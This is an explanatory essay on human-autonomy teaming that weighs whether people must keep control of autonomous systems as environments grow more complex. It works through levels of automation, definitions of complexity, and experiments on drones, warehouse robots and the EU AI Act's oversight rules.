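# Whether people must keep control of autonomous systems as tasks grow more complex

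## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Human–autonomy teaming is the study of teams in which at least one person works on a task with at least one autonomous agent, a computer system that makes some decisions itself and fills a distinct role in the team. The field grew out of older research on automation, and its subjects include warehouse robots, driverless cars and drones that fly alongside piloted aircraft. The designers of a human–autonomy team must settle which decisions the agent may make alone and which stay with a person. A common answer is that this depends on how complex the surroundings are.

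In *Orchestrating Humans and Non-Human Teammates to Counter Security Threats* (2023), Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment claim that people may delegate more decisions to the computer when the environment is simple, but that human control becomes necessary as complexity increases. They also claim that greater complexity tends to impair task resolution (carrying a task through to a successful end), both in teams made up only of people and in teams of people and machines. They repeated these claims almost word for word in 2024. Their example is a fighter pilot who flies against enemy air defences with "loyal wingmen", drones that scout ahead of the fighter and can attack. For the claim about control, they cite *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (2018), by Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, which covers machines that a person and a controller operate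 jointly. For the claim about performance, they cite a 2022 review of experiments on human–autonomy teams by O'Neill and colleagues.

The two statements often appear together, but the one about performance does not support the one about control. Suppose a drone performs worse over a crowded battlefield than over an empty one. Complexity may hurt all-human teams just as much, so the drone's decline is a reason to hand its decisions to a pilot only if the pilot's performance would decline less.

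The word "needed", which the Norwegian researchers use to describe human control, also has more than one possible meaning. It could mean that the task fails without a person, or only that it succeeds less often. It could also mean that a person ought to be responsible for the result whatever the success rate, as when military rules require a pilot to approve a strike even though the drone identifies targets more accurately than the pilot. Experiments can provide evidence about how often a task succeeds without a person, but they cannot settle who ought to be responsible for the result.

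Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) take a similar but narrower position in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*. They write that automation can be highly beneficial for tasks that are simple, repeatable, low in risk and the same in every situation, but may lose its benefits or do harm where tasks are complex, fluid, risky and dependent on context, because it cannot handle situations outside its programming. By automation they mean technology that does a pre-programmed job within a narrow task. They reserve the word autonomy for technology that can learn, respond to situations nobody designed it for and direct its own actions towards a goal. Their warning therefore does not automatically apply to an agent that learns, whereas the Norwegian wording covers any "computer entity". Like many writers, Lyons and colleagues also list complexity and risk together, which makes it hard to tell which of the two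 is the reason for keeping a person in charge.

### Complexity, and what is easily mistaken for it

Stensrud and colleagues define the complexity of an environment as the number of elements in it and the number of relations among them, and its dynamics as the rate at which those elements change. In their air-defence example, complexity is the number of radars, missile launchers and command posts, and dynamics is how much the threat from incoming enemy fighters varies. They assume that the number of friendly aircraft stays constant and that the team must strike the same number of targets however many sites the enemy has. This assumption is useful because it lets the environment become more complex while the amount of work stays the same.

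That definition is about surroundings. Other researchers start from the task. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, looked for simple criteria by which an organisation could decide how to use AI in a given job, and for complexity they adopted a scheme that Robert Wood published in 1986. Wood distinguished three sources:

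- Component complexity is the number and variety of steps in a task and of the separate sources of information that go into it.
- Coordinative complexity lies in the relations between the parts of a task. Where it is high, someone usually has to draw up a schedule or share out resources.
- Dynamic complexity arises when the world changes in the middle of a task in ways that affect it, so that someone has to keep watch and adapt.

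Wood's component and coordinative complexity correspond roughly to the elements and relations in the Norwegian definition. Wood's dynamic complexity is close to what Stensrud and colleagues treat separately as dynamics, so a finding about tasks that are "complex" in Wood's sense may be a finding about change. Dynamic complexity and dynamics are not identical, however. If workers restack shelves along an aisle that a robot never uses, they add to the dynamics of the warehouse without making the robot's task more complex.

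A delivery robot that carries one parcel at a time shows how the kinds of complexity can vary independently. In an empty office corridor at night, it has to leave the storeroom, follow the wall and stop at the fourth door. This task is low in all of Wood's kinds of complexity because it has few elements, they hardly depend on one another, and nothing else moves.

In a busy warehouse, component complexity rises because the robot has to tell apart shelves, forklifts, workers and hundreds of labels. Coordinative complexity rises more. If forty robots share eight aisles and one lift, a robot waiting at the lift holds up those behind it, and a late parcel may hold up a lorry. Conditions also change during a trip, but within limits, because a manager decides who may walk on the floor and when the lorries arrive.

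On a city street the robot meets a greater variety of things than in the warehouse, such as kerbs, dogs, scaffolding and bicycles. Coordinative complexity may fall, since a robot on a single errand shares no timetable with anyone and depends on drivers and pedestrians only for a few seconds at a time. Dynamic complexity rises sharply, because a van can pull onto the pavement or a crossing can close halfway through the trip, and no manager controls these changes.

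Task difficulty differs from task complexity. Difficulty is how demanding a task is for whoever does it, so it can only be assessed for a particular person or machine. Making a timetable for forty robots is routine for a scheduling program but would overwhelm a dispatcher working by hand. Most passers-by can easily guess from a man's posture at the kerb whether he is about to cross, but this may be hard for a robot. Studies often use difficulty in place of complexity, so results about one get reported as results about the other.

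Uncertainty is also a separate concept. Irons and colleagues define it as the performer's perceived inability to predict accurately. It can come from missing information about the problem or the available actions, or from a poor understanding of how the parts of the problem relate and what each action would do. If the lights fail in the empty corridor and dirt covers the robot's camera, the corridor is as simple as before, but the robot has much less information about it. A warehouse where a tracking system reports the position of every cart is complex but not especially uncertain.

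Stakes are the consequences of getting it wrong. If the parcel held a bag of blood for a waiting surgeon instead of printer paper, the stakes would be much higher, though the corridor would be the same. Irons and colleagues list high stakes as a reason for caution separate from complexity. They cite the automation researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who recommend keeping automation of decisions and actions low or moderate where stakes are high, because a person who suddenly has to take over from a failed system may do it badly. That argument would hold even in a very simple environment.

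They also distinguish complexity from variability, which is the range of conditions that can trigger a task and the range of ways to do it. Routine work suits automation well even when it has many steps, because a programmer can specify the conditions in advance.

Moving a robot from a corridor to a street raises nearly all of these at once. If its record differs between the two settings, we cannot attribute the difference to complexity alone. The accident rate might reflect the number of objects, the speed of change or poor visibility, and the harm caused by each accident is separate from all of these.

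### Delegation and human control

Delegation means giving a machine the authority to make a decision or carry out a task without approval of each step. Human control is a person's ability to direct, correct or stop a system in time to change the outcome. A person can delegate a decision and still have control. For example, a dispatcher can let a robot choose its own route and keep control through a live map and a stop button, provided she can press the button before the robot rolls into the road. If she instead had to approve every turn using a frozen video image, she would have very little control, even though she had delegated nothing.

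*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, introduced the usual scale for measuring delegation. The scale has ten levels of automation, from a person who does everything to a computer that does everything. The table paraphrases the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. The right-hand column applies it to the warehouse robot when a parked cart blocks its aisle.

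| Level | What the computer does | The robot at the blocked aisle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts | The operator finds a new route and drives the robot along it |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The screen shows every open route |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows the three shortest routes |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen proposes one route, and the operator may choose another |
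| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The robot stands still until the operator presses "go" |
| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | The robot sets off after ten seconds unless the operator stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The robot takes the detour and reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The operator learns of the detour only by asking |
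| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The software reports the detour only if it predicts a late delivery |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person | The robot takes the detour and the operator has no part in it |

The important change comes between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, the robot makes a detour only if a person approves it. From level 6 onward, it goes ahead unless someone intervenes, so delegation as defined above starts at level 6. Whether people keep control from then on depends on how much time they have to intervene. Ten seconds is plenty of time to veto a detour between shelves, but a decision about an approaching car can't wait that long.

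Experimenters turn positions on the scale into specific duties. In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), each participant monitored four agents that found objects on a mission, and the job was to label every object as a friendly, neutral or enemy target. At level 1 the participant did the labelling. At level 4 the agents suggested a label, and at level 5 they applied one that the participant then had to confirm or change. At level 7 the agents applied the label and the participant could choose whether to review it. Every participant worked at all four levels, in varying order. The agents detected the objects even in the condition called "manual", so the level described who identified the targets, not who searched for them.

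A single number for a whole system hides differences of this kind, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and gave each its own level. At the blocked aisle, the robot's sensors register an obstacle (acquiring), its software classifies the obstacle as a parked cart and estimates how long it will stay (analysing), software or a person chooses between waiting and a detour (deciding), and the wheels turn (acting). A designer could set sensing and steering at level 10 and leave the choice of route at level 4. Irons and colleagues reviewed evidence suggesting that automating the other stages brings more benefits and fewer problems than automating the decision, and that people more readily accept automation of those stages.

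According to *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (2026), a review of studies of people who work with AI, recent research on robots has moved further from the single scale and treats autonomy as having several dimensions. Designers then decide which functions go to the robot, which stay with the person, and how that split should shift as the task and the environment change.

The split is hardly a problem in the empty corridor, where a designer could put all four stages at level 7 or higher and have someone glance at the log once a week.

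In the warehouse, high complexity does not obviously call for a person. Forty robots that get in one another's way are more than a dispatcher can keep track of, so the choice of routes is a good candidate for delegation, along with sensing and steering. Lyons and colleagues mention an automated warehouse cart that might choose its own goals and plan where to place stock while it avoids collisions with people. A supervisor might keep the choice between two late orders if it depends on a promise to a customer that nobody entered in the database. The supervisor would keep that decision because the software lacks that information, which would be just as good a reason in a warehouse with two robots.

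On the street, the robot has to keep control of braking, since a remote operator watching over a video link could hardly react in time. The decision to cross at a broken traffic light could drop to level 5, with the robot waiting at the kerb for approval. The claim about control fits this kind of case best because the situation is unusual, a mistake could injure someone, and the robot can wait. If it couldn't wait, it would be much harder to choose a level for the same decision.

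The scale grades authority over a decision but doesn't specify how a person and a machine divide the work over time. Three arrangements recur in the literature, and Abbink and colleagues trace all of them to work that Sheridan did with Ferrell in the 1960s and with Verplank in the 1970s. In supervisory control, the person sets intermediate goals and the machine reaches some of them by itself, as when a dispatcher enters a list of addresses. In traded control, the two take turns, as when a remote driver steers the robot past roadworks and then hands it back. In shared control, both act on the same task at the same time, as when the driver steers with a joystick that pushes back near a wall. Supervision can be uncomfortable work. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) said that automation was creating more and more jobs in which operators have great responsibility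 and very little to do.

Researchers who use these terms in the same way still disagree about who should make decisions in complex conditions. Some hold that people must take more control as complexity grows, because machines fail in situations their designers did not foresee. Others would delegate more to machines, because people cannot keep track of so many elements changing so quickly. A third group would stop dividing decisions between person and machine in advance, and would instead design systems so that each can observe, predict and direct the other. Stensrud and colleagues lean toward this third view for the most complex conditions.

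## The case for human control in complex environments

The case for keeping people in control as complexity grows starts from the limits of machines. It runs in four steps:

1. A machine works reliably only in the conditions its designers planned for.
2. A complex environment takes the machine outside those conditions often and without warning.
3. Outside those conditions, people adapt better than the machine.
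4. People must therefore stay in control wherever the environment is complex.

Suppose engineers have prepared the delivery robot for kerbs, crossings and parked vans. One afternoon a water main bursts, the police close a crossing, and an officer waves pedestrians through a petrol station instead. A remote operator watching on screen understands what to do, even if she has never seen this happen before. The robot has no rule for an officer's wave. The engineers can add one, but it won't cover the next unexpected event.

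Engineers can't keep adding rules to cover every situation, because the number of possible combinations grows too fast. If ten things on a route can each be normal or abnormal, there are 1,024 combinations, and with twenty things there are more than a million. Engineers can test a good share of the situations that might arise in an empty corridor, but only a tiny fraction of those that might arise on a street. Most combinations are harmless, since a barking dog doesn't change what a closed crossing means. How many matter depends on how much the elements affect one another. Stensrud and colleagues include these effects, which they call relations, in their definition of complexity.

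Some published evidence supports the claims that machines end up outside the conditions they were designed for and that people cope better there. Irons and colleagues cite Cummings and Bruni (2009) for the view that automated systems are typically brittle and handle changing or highly interdependent situations badly. Uncertainty also makes people slower and less accurate, but experienced people cope by weighing pros and cons, using rules of thumb, remembering similar cases and settling for a solution that is good enough. They also draw on knowledge that nobody has written down, such as a dispatcher's memory of which underpass floods after rain. Rule-based software can't use such knowledge until someone turns it into rules.

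Psychologists at the Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin compare two groups of people, rather than people and machines: developers, who try to deal with events in advance, and operators, who deal with them when they happen. Developers can write algorithms for predictable problems, but unpredictable ones need an operator. But analyses of accidents show that developers cannot think of every combination of disturbances and that operators fall short in speed and accuracy. Unlike developers, operators know what has actually gone wrong, though they may have only seconds to act on it.

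The argument is weaker for machines that learn. Lyons and colleagues call a machine autonomous only if it can respond to situations nobody designed it for. The argument's first step is false for any machine that can do this, and only tests can show whether a particular machine can.

### Predictability, stakes and complexity

Stensrud and colleagues support their claim about control by citing Abbink and colleagues, who discuss it in two sentences of their introduction. Abbink and colleagues write that full automation is possible in environments that are predictable with high accuracy and where the consequences of failure are acceptable, and they give a conveyor belt as an example. They write that in more complex and unpredictable environments, "some form of human control is needed to achieve ..." in the robot's overall task.

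They report no experiment on this and cite none for the two sentences. Their paper is conceptual. It defines shared control, offers some principles for designing and evaluating it, reviews work in four fields, and proposes a framework that relates shared control to other arrangements. They make the remark about conveyor belts as background, to explain why robots still need people. It may well be true, but it isn't evidence that human control becomes necessary at some level of complexity.

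The two sentences also use different conditions. The one about full automation refers to predictability and the consequences of failure, while the one about human control refers to complexity and unpredictability. Stensrud and colleagues mention only complexity when they restate the idea.

These conditions do not always occur together. A robot vacuum cleaner works in a fairly complex room, among toys, cables and pets, and nobody can predict that room accurately. People still leave the machine unattended because the worst likely outcome is a poorly cleaned floor. A lift failure could kill someone, but lifts travel in simple, predictable shafts, and engineers have made failures rare enough for lifts to run without an attendant. What counts as "adequate performance" depends on the stakes, so a living room and an operating theatre could be equally complex and still need very different amounts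 of human control.

The phrase "some form" covers a person who does the whole job by hand, one who approves a plan, and a driver who works the pedals together with a controller. The last is shared control, the subject of the paper. Abbink and colleagues' claim is therefore consistent with a machine doing most of the work in a complex environment. They say the purpose of human control is adequate performance, so their sentence gives no reason to keep a person in charge of a machine that already performs adequately alone.

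### Why a machine's abilities change with the situation

Abbink and colleagues offer a better argument later in the paper. They point out that a robot's abilities are "situated", meaning that what it can do depends on where it is and what is going on. An operator who has seen a robot succeed in one situation may therefore expect too much of it in another.

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the car in front, illustrates the case for human control. The driver chooses the distance with a button and takes her foot off the accelerator. The system tracks the car in front less well in bad weather, and may suddenly lose it in a sharp bend or a roundabout. It can accelerate and brake only within limits. A driver may use it for an hour on a motorway without trouble, then find on a curving exit road that it has lost the car in front.

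This example supports the claim that machines leave the conditions they were designed for with little warning, but gives less support to the claim that complexity is the cause. Rain creates uncertainty by depriving the sensors of information. The system can fail on a sharp bend with only one car ahead, which is a simple traffic situation. A roundabout has more elements that affect one another, but the system fails there because the car in front turns out of view. The system handles a motorway full of cars moving at a steady speed without much difficulty.

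Dense traffic did cause trouble in a road study that Abbink and colleagues describe, conducted on expressways around Minneapolis and Saint Paul. Drivers had to switch cruise control back on each time traffic had slowed below the system's minimum speed, and had to brake themselves whenever the car needed to slow by more than 2.5 metres per second squared. The problem seems to have been the traffic's dynamics, its stopping and starting, more than the number of cars. Compared with both cruise control and driving without help, drivers preferred an accelerator pedal that pushed back against the foot as the gap closed, mainly because switching cruise control off and on annoyed them. This evidence concerns comfort, and it favours driver and machine acting together over the driver doing everything.

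The operator's abilities also depend on the situation, as Abbink and colleagues acknowledge. The rain that hides a car from a sensor also hides it from the driver, so a list of the machine's weaknesses can't show that the driver would do better.

Comparing human and machine control requires tests outside the conditions that engineers built the machine for. Abbink and colleagues concede that researchers on shared control, including themselves, have often tested their systems on the tasks they designed them for. These tests hide the systems' limits, and the case for human control depends on those limits.

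### Routine and uncertain phases of work

The need for human control may also vary within a single job. Studies of high-stakes teams repeatedly find that people consider higher AI autonomy more acceptable and less disruptive in routine, predictable phases of work, according to *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, the 2026 review of people who work with AI. People prefer lower autonomy when the work becomes uncertain or irreversible, or requires delicate trade-offs.

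The review's clearest example is the response to a cyberattack, where later actions are more ambiguous and have greater consequences. An agent might sort thousands of alerts by itself, but a team would probably want to approve its proposal to disconnect a hospital's main server. Although the network is equally complex at both moments, the team wants more say over the server because disconnecting it could do irreversible harm.

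Most of the evidence for this pattern is about people's opinions. In *Adapt and Overcome*, Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues (2023) surveyed 103 people using ten short scenarios about an AI teammate's level of autonomy in incident response, then interviewed 22 of them. They concluded that a team can set an agent's autonomy for each cycle of work according to how formal the processes are and how predictable the tasks are. Because the participants were judging scenarios, designers can use their answers to learn what people would accept, but not to determine whether a team with less autonomous agents would stop more attacks.

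The reviewers' other source for the pattern is a framework for simulating drivers' behaviour, which they describe as a mainly methodological contribution. They discuss the pattern under the heading of performance, although neither source measured how real teams performed at different levels of autonomy. They did not formally appraise the quality of the 104 studies they reviewed, on the grounds that the methods were too varied for a single standard.

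Two other studies in the review come closer to measuring what human control adds. In a simulated driving task, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024) used a program that learned when to switch control between a human and an AI. It switched only when a safety rule was about to be broken, and the human and AI together did better than either alone. Islam and colleagues (2025) studied a defence task in which people corrected an AI agent's behaviour at selected points while the agent kept control of execution. The corrections improved the agent's learning and required less human effort than full manual control.

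These results support keeping a person involved, though the person's role in them was small and carefully placed. They don't show that this role should grow as tasks become more complex. To show that, researchers would have to run the same team on simple and complex versions of a task and find that the best division of work gives the person more to do in the complex version.

### Errors that are hard to spot

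Control over a machine is of little use to someone who can't tell when the machine is wrong. Irons and colleagues cite a chapter by van Wezel, Cegarra and Hoc (2010), *Allocating Functions to Human and Algorithm in Scheduling*, for the claims that AI helps with complex tasks and that people find its errors harder to identify and correct as complexity rises.

The chapter is about planning and scheduling. Earlier research on dividing work between people and computers had focused on settings such as nuclear plants and air traffic control, where people decide under time pressure and mistakes are dangerous. Van Wezel and colleagues analysed how scheduling differs from such work and proposed a model for it. The claim about errors therefore comes from a setting where a person often has time to check a plan before anyone carries it out. Errors would presumably be at least as hard to catch in a cockpit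 or on a street.

This difficulty is a reason against full automation, since the forty warehouse robots will carry out a faulty timetable if nobody notices the fault. But it is also a reason to doubt that a human overseer will help. Suppose a program produces 1,000 simple timetables, 40 of them faulty. A supervisor repairs 32 and spoils 10 good ones, which leaves 18 faulty. The program then produces 1,000 complex timetables, 100 of them faulty. The supervisor repairs only 30 of these, and she spoils 36 good ones because many good timetables also look strange to her. The company ends up with 106 faulty timetables, six more than if she had left them alone.

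The numbers are invented, but in general checking helps only if the checker fixes more mistakes than she introduces. As complexity rises, she can end up fixing fewer and introducing more. The supervisor might do better to draw up the timetables herself, but only if she would make fewer than 100 mistakes in 1,000, which is unlikely with forty robots. If she would make more, greater complexity is a reason to give her less control over the timetable.

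The trouble may also lie in the program rather than the warehouse. In *The Role of Algorithm and Result Comprehensibility of Automated Scheduling on Complacency*, Cegarra and Hoc (2008) examined complacency, the habit of accepting a machine's proposals without question, in people who repair machine-made production schedules. They noted that a complex algorithm can hide important constraints. A supervisor who can't see why the program kept a robot waiting at the lift can't judge whether it should have. A program she could follow would make her checks more useful without giving her more of the work.

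### The argument from responsibility

Accountability is a separate argument for human control from performance. It would still apply if a machine did better than people even in complex and surprising conditions, although performance alone would then favour leaving the decisions to the machine. Somebody has to answer for decisions that can kill or injure people or deprive them of their rights. A machine cannot do so, because it has no standing to accept blame or make amends, and it would be unfair to blame a person who had no influence on the outcome. A person must therefore have control over such decisions.

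Irons and colleagues write that social or ethical reasons may call for direct human control even when automation is technically feasible. As an example, they note that a large language model can write a scientific manuscript, but most publishers prohibit researchers from handing the job over entirely.

The argument for human control depends on whether a decision carries moral responsibility, however simple or complex the task is. Switching off a patient's ventilator is a simple act, but few people would want a machine to make that decision alone. A warehouse timetable may have thousands of interdependent parts and still raise no question of moral responsibility.

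Complexity may even undermine the kind of control the argument requires. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that philosophers commonly place on moral responsibility. The person must have caused or contributed to the outcome, and she must have understood the situation well enough. The second condition is harder to meet when the situation has more elements and relations. A supervisor who approves a timetable she can't follow has formal authority over it, but it is hard to blame her for the outcome.

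Irons and colleagues also cite the principle that people should have control over the decisions for which they are held responsible, particularly when stakes are high. An organisation can respect this principle either by giving the supervisor more control or by holding the manufacturer or the company responsible instead of her. The argument therefore supports giving her control only if there is some reason why she, in particular, should be responsible for the result.

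Faas and colleagues tested how much choice people need before they feel responsible. Their 274 participants watched videos of an autonomous delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, the screen showed six actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the others as unsafe. In the first nine situations, it always left the right action available. The researchers designed the tenth so that every action ended in a crash, and then asked participants how responsible they felt.

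People with only one available action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six. They also felt they had understood less and contributed less to the crash. The number of actions made no significant difference among the other three groups, so two real alternatives seem to have been enough.

The people given only one action also made better decisions than everyone else, because that action was the right one. Removing some of the wrong options but leaving a choice brought no significant improvement. In this experiment, the design that made flights safer was also the one that weakened people's sense of responsibility. Someone who requires human control over a better machine to preserve responsibility may have to accept more crashes.

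The group with one action was roughly at level 5 on the scale of automation, where the computer proposes an action and carries it out only if a person approves. People in this group refused in only about 3 per cent of their decisions, and the other groups rejected all the proposed actions even less often. Refusing wouldn't have saved the drone. Faas and colleagues call such an option a pseudo-choice, and suggest that a person with no better option risks becoming a scapegoat.

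The experiment is a limited test of the argument. It measured whether people felt responsible, which is different from whether they were. Most participants were inexperienced with drones, the crashes had no real consequences, and the researchers did not vary the complexity of the situations.

A study of pandemic triage by Van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) suggests that a person need not decide every case to remain morally engaged. Teams in a simulation had to decide which patients to treat. They reported more engagement and control when the AI advised and a person decided than when the AI had full control. Their reports were similarly favourable when people chose which cases to pass to the AI. Under full automation they felt less moral pressure. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, which reviews the study, interprets this as a sign of disengagement rather than welcome relief. Passing on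 selected cases is a form of delegation, so some delegation seems compatible with a sense of responsibility for all the cases.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems and contains no exemption for systems that are more accurate than their overseers. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

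Even so, the article supports the argument from responsibility less than it may appear to. Its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which is largely an argument from performance. It also allows a great deal of delegation, because a person who can stop a system or reverse its decisions need not approve each one. The article is stricter about systems that use faces or other bodily features to identify people at a distance. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

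The drone experiment shows how hard it could be to judge whether a design meets this standard. Participants with one available action could formally override the AI by rejecting its proposal, but they had no useful way to exercise that power. Faas and colleagues agree with Sterz and colleagues (2024) that oversight based on pseudo-choices should not satisfy the Act.

Article 14 requires oversight measures in proportion to a system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context in which people use it, not to the complexity of its environment. A program that ranks job applicants can count as high-risk because of its effects on them, however simple its surroundings are.

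## The case for delegating more as complexity rises

A complex environment may exceed a person's limits before it exceeds a machine's. Supporters of greater delegation argue that a crowded environment has more parts than one person can follow, and that these parts affect one another faster than a person can decide what to do. A computer that tracks all the parts at once loses less performance as their number grows. On this view, delegation helps most in the busiest and fastest conditions, where Stensrud and colleagues would put a person in control.

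Suppose the warehouse dispatcher had to steer all forty robots herself. If she needs five seconds to check whether a robot is in trouble, she can check four robots in twenty seconds, but checking forty takes three minutes and twenty seconds. A robot that jams just after she checks it can block an aisle for most of that time. The number of pairs of robots that could get in each other's way grows even faster, from six with four robots to 780 with forty.

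Giving orders takes time. While an operator in charge of forty robots types a new route for one, the other thirty-nine keep following their old instructions, and the aisle she chose may be full by the time she finishes. A scheduling program can read every robot's position at once and send out all the routes together.

Earlier studies also found that people struggle to control several vehicles at once. *Teammates Instead of Tools* cites a simulated surveillance mission in which one operator controlled four vehicles. The operator's workload was above the acceptable limit for most of the mission, and results suffered particularly when the operator had to communicate. The paper also cites work in which people tracked targets better with two vehicles but had trouble managing three or more. According to *Swarm Metaverse for Multi-Level Autonomy Using Digital Twins*, people perform better when they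 supervise robot swarms than when they steer the robots' low-level actions, because steering exhausts them, forces them to switch between tasks and reduces their awareness of the whole situation.

Overload alone doesn't settle the matter, since the machine's performance may fall even further than the person's.

### How a person loses control

Some supporters of delegation go further and argue that people lose control altogether once a task becomes too complex and fast for them to reason about. The controller stops planning and only reacts, and her reactions cause new problems that leave her even less time to think. By then she can no longer act soon enough to change the outcome, so keeping her in charge preserves only the appearance of control.

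Hubbard, Kott and Martin (2016), in *Inducing and Mitigating a Self-Reinforcing Degradation in Decision-making Teams*, built a mathematical model of such a collapse. A headquarters issues commands to workers in the field. Some commands are wrong, and each wrong one leads the field to send back new requests for decisions. Two equations describe the load from one moment, k, to the next:

x₁(k+1) = x₂(k) + u(k)

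x₂(k+1) = K · x₁(k) · f(x₁(k))

Here x₁ is the number of decisions that headquarters makes per unit of time, x₂ is the number of requests from the field, and u is the number of new orders from above. K is the number of new requests that each error causes. The share of decisions that are wrong, f, depends on the load:

f(x) = 1 − 1/(1 + e^((x−a)/b))

This is an S-shaped curve. Errors are rare at low loads and occur in half of all decisions at load a. The error rate climbs more steeply when b is smaller.

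Suppose the headquarters is a dispatcher, with a = 20 decisions a minute, b = 2 and K = 2. If 12 new tasks arrive each minute, her load settles at about 12.6 decisions a minute, and she gets 2.4 per cent of them wrong. If 13 arrive, her load never settles, because her mistakes create extra requests, which lead to more mistakes. After eight rounds she still gets only about 10 per cent of her decisions wrong, but by the twelfth she gets 95 per cent wrong, so a manager watching her error rate would have little warning.

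Delegation can prevent the collapse by lowering K. If the robots could clear most jams themselves, so that each wrong order caused only half a new request on average, she would cope with 13 tasks a minute and get about 3 per cent of her decisions wrong. Hubbard and colleagues recommend giving lower levels more power to act and using command by negation, in which subordinates go ahead unless a superior objects, much like level 6 on the scale of automation.

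The model makes the argument precise but doesn't test it. Hubbard and colleagues used no data from people at work, and they deliberately represented workload by the rate of requests, leaving out the complexity of each decision. The S-shaped curve comes mostly from simple laboratory tasks, and they acknowledge that evidence for it in complex team decisions is scarce. The decision-makers in the model can also be artificial agents, so a scheduling program with too little capacity could collapse in the same way, and the model doesn't show whether a person would do so sooner.

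One experiment gives the idea some support. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) describes a study of 20 male students at the Université Bretagne Sud who managed the fuel of a simulated aircraft. They had to keep two tanks near 2,500 units by switching pumps that sometimes broke down. Each student did the fuel task by itself for seven minutes, then did two more seven-minute sequences with a second task added. Every sequence began with three easier minutes, followed by four harder ones in which a pump stayed broken for a long time.

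The researchers sorted performance into four modes of control from Hollnagel's model. In the strategic mode, the student stayed within the limits and kept a large safety margin in at least one tank. In the tactical mode, the margins were smaller. The opportunistic mode involved small errors, and the scrambled mode involved serious errors. As the task became more complex, scrambled control rose from 4 cases to 15, opportunistic control rose from 3 to 10, and tactical control fell from 26 to 3.

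The 56 cases at each level of complexity are repeated observations of the 20 students over the three sequences, although Rauffet sometimes calls them participants. The overall mix of modes changed significantly in every sequence, but the increase in scrambled control was significant by itself only when students did the fuel task alone (p = 0.03).

Cases of strategic control also rose from 23 to 28. As complexity increased, 19 of the 23 cases that began in the strategic mode stayed there, while more than half of the tactical ones moved to a worse mode. A large safety margin seems to have protected students from the broken pump. An employer might get the same protection without delegating anything, by training dispatchers to keep spare capacity.

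The design also limits what we can conclude from the experiment about lost control. The harder period always came second and lasted a minute longer, which gave students more time to let a tank run low. The researchers inferred the modes from tank levels, so "scrambled" describes a poor result, whether or not the student had stopped planning. Adding a second task didn't push students into worse modes, apparently because they were learning as they went, although they may also have neglected the second task. The students also had no machine to delegate to, so we don't know whether a program faced with the same broken pump would have kept the tanks level.

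### What people gain when agents do more

Two other experiments did vary how much people could hand over. Schlafly, Prabhakar and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative robots can augment human cognition in regret-sensitive tasks*, put 25 experienced video-game players in a virtual city, where they collected treasure and avoided adversaries. Three drones scouted ahead and marked possible adversaries on a small map. Each participant completed ten five-minute trials in random order, with four ways of controlling the drones and one condition without drones:

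- With waypoint control, the participant drew a path for each drone.
- With user coverage control, the participant shaded areas of interest on a tablet and the drones divided up the search.
- With shared coverage control, the drones gave equal weight to the participant's shading and their own estimate of where to look.
- With fully autonomous coverage control, the drones chose where to look without instructions.

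Communicating with drones through waypoints becomes a burden as the number of drones grows. Giving one drone a new path took four actions, so redirecting all three drones took twelve, and participants often updated only one. Shading an area took three actions regardless of the number of drones. At those rates, directing forty drones would take 160 actions with waypoints and three with shading.

Participants gave fewer instructions as the drones became more autonomous. They also had more mental capacity to spare, which the researchers measured by the average time between heartbeats, since the heart beats faster under mental load. Spare capacity was lowest with waypoint control, even lower than with no drones.

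People's own decisions improved too. At each crossroads, a program calculated which turn had the highest expected score, given what the participant could know at that moment. Regret, the difference between that score and the expected score of the turn the participant took, fell significantly as the drones' autonomy rose. Because the program used only the information available to the participant, better scouting by the drones can't by itself explain the improvement.

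The final scores are less encouraging for full delegation. Only shared coverage control did significantly better than having no drones (p = 0.031), and even this result is fragile because the researchers compared four arrangements with the no-drone condition and describe no correction for multiple comparisons. A standard strict correction would have required a p-value below 0.0125. With full autonomy, participants had plenty of spare capacity, but they couldn't tell the drones where they planned to go next.

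Schlafly and colleagues varied the environment by replacing a quarter of the buildings in one version of the city with parks and other open spaces, and they report stronger statistical trends in that version. They call it more complex because it offered more chances to make a serious mistake. But a city with fewer buildings could just as well be called simpler if complexity means the number of elements. A direct test of whether autonomy helped more in one city than in the other would also be better evidence than stronger trends. The result is compatible with the claim that delegation helps most in complex conditions, but this depends on how complexity is defined.

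In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, people handed over part of the main decision, which was how to label soldiers that four drones had found. They also chose a safe route for a convoy at the end of each mission. The table gives the averages for the 41 people included in the analysis.

| Level of automation | Targets correct | Workload score | Stress score | People who chose the wrong route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
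| 1: the person labels | 84.3% | 61.2 | 10.1 | 4 |
| 4: the agent suggests a label | 85.0% | 60.8 | 10.6 | 0 |
| 5: the agent labels, the person confirms | 89.1% | 54.0 | 7.4 | 1 |
| 7: the agent labels, the person may review | 88.5% | 52.6 | 8.0 | 2 |

Accuracy, workload and stress were significantly better at levels 5 and 7 than at levels 1 and 4. A suggestion alone saved no effort because people still had to examine each picture and enter a label.

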